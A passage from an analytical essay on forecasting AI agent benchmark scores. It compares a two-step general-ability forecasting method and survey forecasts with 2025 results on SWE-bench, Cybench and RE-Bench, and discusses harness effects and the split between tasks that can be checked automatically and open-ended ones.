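In this model, a lag is a fixed delay. A benchmark's score reaches 50% when the rating is −*f*/*e*. As an invented example, suppose the best ratings rise by 100 points a year, and a computer-use test requires a rating 200 points higher than a language test does for a score of 50%. The computer-use score will then reach 50% two years after the language score.

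Pimpale and colleagues checked the method on 38 older models by fitting it to the earlier ones and predicting the later ones. Its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions made directly from the release date. But all six benchmarks tested models' written answers, so the check didn't show that the method would work for agents.

Their forecasts for agents came due in January 2026. The table compares them with the median forecasts from AI Digest's survey, which closed shortly before the paper appeared, and with the results at the end of 2025:

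| Benchmark | Two-step forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On coding and hacking, the formula's errors were almost the same as the people's. On RE-Bench it did much worse. It predicted that agents would reach expert level, a score of 1, around December 2026. They reached it about a year earlier, which was still within the 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. The forecast assumed that little effort would go into the harness, and the researchers had warned that it might be too low for that reason. They had also fitted the method mostly to models from before the shift to longer reasoning.

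General ability evidently helps predict benchmark scores, since two of the three year-ahead forecasts were within 16 points of the actual results. But it doesn't account for the harness, which can greatly change a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems in the researchers' simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, and no single rating can predict both scores. Pimpale and colleagues didn't make a forecast for OSWorld, where harnesses have had effects at least as large.

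### What a script can check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) divides tasks differently, describing a "growing chasm" between those whose results are easy to verify and those that are open-ended. Computer use includes both kinds. Scripts can check most of OSWorld 2.0, so a forecaster who accepts this division should expect agents to keep improving quickly on that benchmark. Planning a wedding is more open-ended, because no script can check whether the couple will like the result.

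Dividing tasks by whether a computer can check the result fits several findings better than dividing them into language and computer use. The best models scored 98% on office tasks graded by a script, while METR's researchers judged that none of the AI evaluations designed by models, a purely written task, were good enough to use. Training may explain the difference, since models can practise millions of times on tasks whose results a computer can check.

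The evidence that the chasm is growing is much weaker. Their article cites the study involving the two rejected papers, but that study, which all three of them helped to write, measured performance at only one point in time. METR's November update had too few open-ended tasks to estimate a rate of progress. Agents have also had some success outside benchmarks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, which the researchers considered avoidable, and at one point forgot where it had stored some credentials.

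This view fits a forecast in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which sets out expectations shared by people who disagree about AI's long-term course. The paper predicts that existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, while AI continues to fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless a much stronger general AI arrives first. The benchmark prediction is on course for computer use, since the original OSWorld is already close to saturation. The prediction about routine tasks is hard to score, because almost any system will fail at one of them.

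Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does. If they are right, the two-year lag matters less for the economy than for benchmark forecasts, because a firm that needs five years to reorganise its accounts department won't finish two years sooner just because agents become capable two years sooner. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own research, and they continue to test it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which would give a first indication of how fast agents are improving at open-ended research.
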